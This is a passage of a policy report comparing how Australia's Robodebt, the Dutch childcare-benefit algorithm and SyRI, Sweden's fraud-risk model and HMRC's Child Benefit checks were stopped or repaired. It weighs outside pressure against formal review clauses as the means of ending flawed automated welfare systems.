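Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed benefit overpayments. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, but its flaw resembled the one the caseworker suspected. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a seasonal worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then claims benefits for the next 13 and truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If someone in her position could not explain the difference, the government decided that she owed it money.

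The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

The government had written warnings from the beginning. In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal to Cabinet then did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The government therefore never asked parliament for a law to authorise the scheme, so there was no statute to contain an expiry date or a review clause.

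People could appeal, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging. The department accepted these defeats rather than appeal to the tribunal's next level, where the rulings would have been public, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. Appeals worked for some of the people who made them, but nothing forced the department to apply the rulings more widely. This plausibly prolonged the harm by more than two years. A later Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017.

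The Australian government stopped Robodebt in November 2019, when it faced a test case and a new class action. A year later it agreed to repay A$751 million, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. In 2021 a court approved a settlement of about A$112 million.

Robodebt had already ended when Labor won the 2022 election, but the change of government helped to repair the damage. Labor set up the Royal Commission, which disclosed thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved up to A$475 million in further compensation.

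Labor also had a political reason to pursue the matter. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland blamed the harm on the policies of "the former Liberal government". The last payments should arrive by July 2028, more than 13 years after the first legal warning.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and SyRI

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit applications, according to *AI Debris* (2026). The algorithm was only part of the scandal. Officials often demanded back a whole year of benefits over a small paperwork mistake, which harmed tens of thousands of families.

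Parents had a right to object and go to court, but appeals usually achieved little because, until October 2019, the country's highest court for benefits cases accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. Each failed appeal also made the practice look more lawful. Parents did not know why the system had flagged them, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The lack of usable reasons plausibly prolonged the harm, though better reasons would not have been enough to end it while the court upheld the rule.

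In March 2017 a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority advised it to compensate one group of parents. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families and also recommended compensation. Reporters and several members of parliament pursued the case over the next two years. The authority stopped using the algorithm in 2019, but it is unclear which of these pressures made it stop. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, so here too the political upheaval followed the withdrawal.

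Johnson and colleagues report that the government paid €30,000 to every family it had falsely accused, but they seem to confuse this scandal with SyRI, a separate system that linked data from public bodies to flag possible fraud. Civil liberties groups and a trade union challenged SyRI, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life.

The groups won without having to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest, so they could challenge the system as a whole rather than appeal against a single decision. An individual would have found it much harder to bring a case, since people generally did not know whether SyRI had processed their data.

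### Sweden's fraud-risk model

In Sweden, a formal review found a problem with an automated system, but nobody had to act on it. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the country's Social Insurance Agency had used machine learning since 2013 to select people for fraud checks. One model covered a benefit for parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2018 an independent inspectorate concluded that this model did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected the finding and kept using the model. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

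Outside critics could do little without data. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, requested documents for three years, and the agency refused nearly every request. But the inspectorate released the data behind its 2018 report, which covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them and the agency had chosen the rest at random, which made it possible to compare the two groups.

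Lighthouse Reports calculated that, among people who had made no mistakes in their applications, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be investigated, and people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as other Swedes. Disparities were smaller on other measures of fairness. For example, among people the model selected, men were only 1.08 times as likely as women to have made a mistake. The agency argued that selection was no disadvantage because a human investigator made the final decision, but payments could stop during an investigation.

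Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published their findings in November 2024. In June 2025 IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened an inquiry. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article. The agency stopped using the model within about two months. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful or ordering a search for past mistakes. The agency had refused to tell reporters how many people its algorithms had flagged.

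The agency told Computer Weekly that it stopped using the model so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU AI Act. It also said it had no plans to bring the model back, partly because it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. Having this data could have made the withdrawal easier, so press coverage may not have been the only cause.

Applicants had a formal right to appeal, but they did not know that an algorithm had selected them. It probably mattered more that the agency had no duty to respond to the inspectorate. If its authority to use the model had expired in 2019, the agency would have had to defend the model soon after the 2018 finding. The problem may be general. Riksrevisionen (2026), Sweden's national audit office, examined how seven state agencies, including this one, try to prevent ethnic discrimination in their decisions.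 It concluded that the agencies mainly reacted to events and were weakest at identifying risks beforehand.

### Some systems are easier to stop than others

The Australian, Dutch and Swedish systems all flagged people who might have been overpaid. A government can stop such checks without interrupting anyone's benefits, so providing a manual fallback was not the main obstacle to withdrawing any of the three. The invented agency's system would be harder to withdraw because it decides who gets paid.

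Johnson and colleagues found that organisations abandoned stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms that other processes depended on. When American courts ruled against algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to scramble to create a new process, including training human assessors. The ease of stopping Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that an agency could stop an eligibility system.

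The UK repaired a benefits check much faster than any of these governments withdrew theirs. In August 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, began using travel records to find Child Benefit claimants who seemed to have left the country. It had suspended 23,794 claims by October and later confirmed that 59% were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC made changes within two to four weeks of problems emerging. It restarted some payments automatically and let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone.

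Claimants noticed at once that their payments had stopped, and HMRC answered over 22,500 calls about the scheme in seven months. HMRC also knew of a simple remedy, which was to restore the check of payroll records it had used in the pilot but dropped from the full rollout. Having the earlier process available helped in much the same way as a manual fallback would.

HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026 and expects it to save £366 million over five years. By April, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of only £3,200 in compensation.

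### After the withdrawal

Organisations that switch off a system usually do not reconsider its past decisions, as Johnson and colleagues found in most of the cases they studied. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing. After protests in 2020, however, British exam boards replaced all the A-level grades that an algorithm had produced with teachers' assessments.

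*AI Debris* describes other ways the effects can persist. Staff may keep using a system's categories and thresholds as informal best practice, and its outputs can remain in official records and influence later decisions. If the benefits agency shut down its system but left "high risk" labels in claimants' files, a new caseworker might treat the same seasonal workers with suspicion.

A withdrawn technology can also be sold elsewhere. After Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing product, the company changed its name to Geolitica and kept selling its software. *To Build or Not to Build?* excluded some apparent withdrawals because the organisation had later resumed using the system or had changed only one feature.

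### What the collections leave out

A list of cancelled systems, like a count of abolished agencies, doesn't show how often governments end flawed ones. The collections contain few comparable systems that stayed in use, so they also can't show what would have happened if a cancelled system had attracted less attention.

Researchers in Finland found that public-sector projects using generative AI often continued even when the tools performed badly, because officials had persuasive justifications that made the projects hard to stop (AlphaGalileo, *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*).

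The collections also leave out withdrawals that governments did not announce. Tech Monitor reports that the British welfare department dropped six AI prototypes that had run into problems such as scalability and reliability, and that the public learned of this only through freedom of information requests. Because an internal review that works well may leave no public trace, the collections probably overstate the role of journalists and understate that of routine checks.

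Famous scandals are a poor guide to ordinary failures. Robodebt affected enough people to support a class action and a national inquiry. A flaw that caused one city to wrongly refuse 200 people might never attract a reporter or a law firm, so correcting it would depend much more on the city's own checks.

### Outside pressure or formal clauses?

One reading of this record is that outside pressure and political will get systems withdrawn, and clauses matter little. Officials in all three countries received serious written criticism years before they stopped using the systems. Australian officials kept averaging incomes after tribunal defeats, and the Swedish agency rejected its inspectorate's findings. A ministry that wants the savings can publish a superficial review, renew an expiring power or give false reasons, as Robodebt's Cabinet proposal did. Oregon dropped its screening tool within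 two weeks of bad publicity. On this view, funding legal aid, investigative journalism and claimants' organisations would do more good than adding another clause.

Clauses may instead matter because they create the records, dates and legal standing that outsiders need to challenge a system. The Swedish reporters could test the model only because an official reviewer had collected data on it, and the groups that defeated SyRI needed a right to sue.

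Set review dates could also have given critics an earlier opportunity to challenge these systems. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* recommends an evaluation after three years, which would have fallen in 2016 for the Dutch and Swedish systems and in mid-2018 for Robodebt, more than a year before that scheme ended.

Supporters of the first reading can reply that evidence often reaches the public without a clause. The documents that led to more compensation for Robodebt victims came from a Royal Commission that a new government chose to set up. But the commission could uncover the 2014 legal advice only because officials had written it down and someone looked for it.

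Sweden is the best test of the three cases because the record and the pressure came at different times. The agency kept using the model for six years after the inspectorate's report, then stopped about eight months after the press used the report's data in its coverage. This suggests that the record was not enough on its own but made the later pressure much more effective. However, this is only one case, and the AI Act and the new employer data could explain part of the timing.

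Robodebt suggests that a safeguard such as record-keeping may help the people a system has harmed even when it does little to stop the system. Pressure from lawsuits ended the scheme before the claimants' lawyers had seen the most damaging documents, but those documents helped raise the compensation from A$112 million to as much as A$587 million.

A better test would compare flawed systems that received similar press coverage. If formal records matter, governments will have withdrawn the systems with published evaluations sooner. Researchers can't make this comparison properly without knowing which systems exist, which is one reason to support the public registers that Redden and colleagues recommend.

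A benefits agency could adopt a rule that if a tribunal rejects the same method in three cases, the agency must publish the rulings and stop using the method within 90 days unless the legislature votes to keep it. In Australia, such a rule could have forced a decision on income averaging in 2017. It would also have given reporters and lawyers a date on which to ask whether the government had complied.
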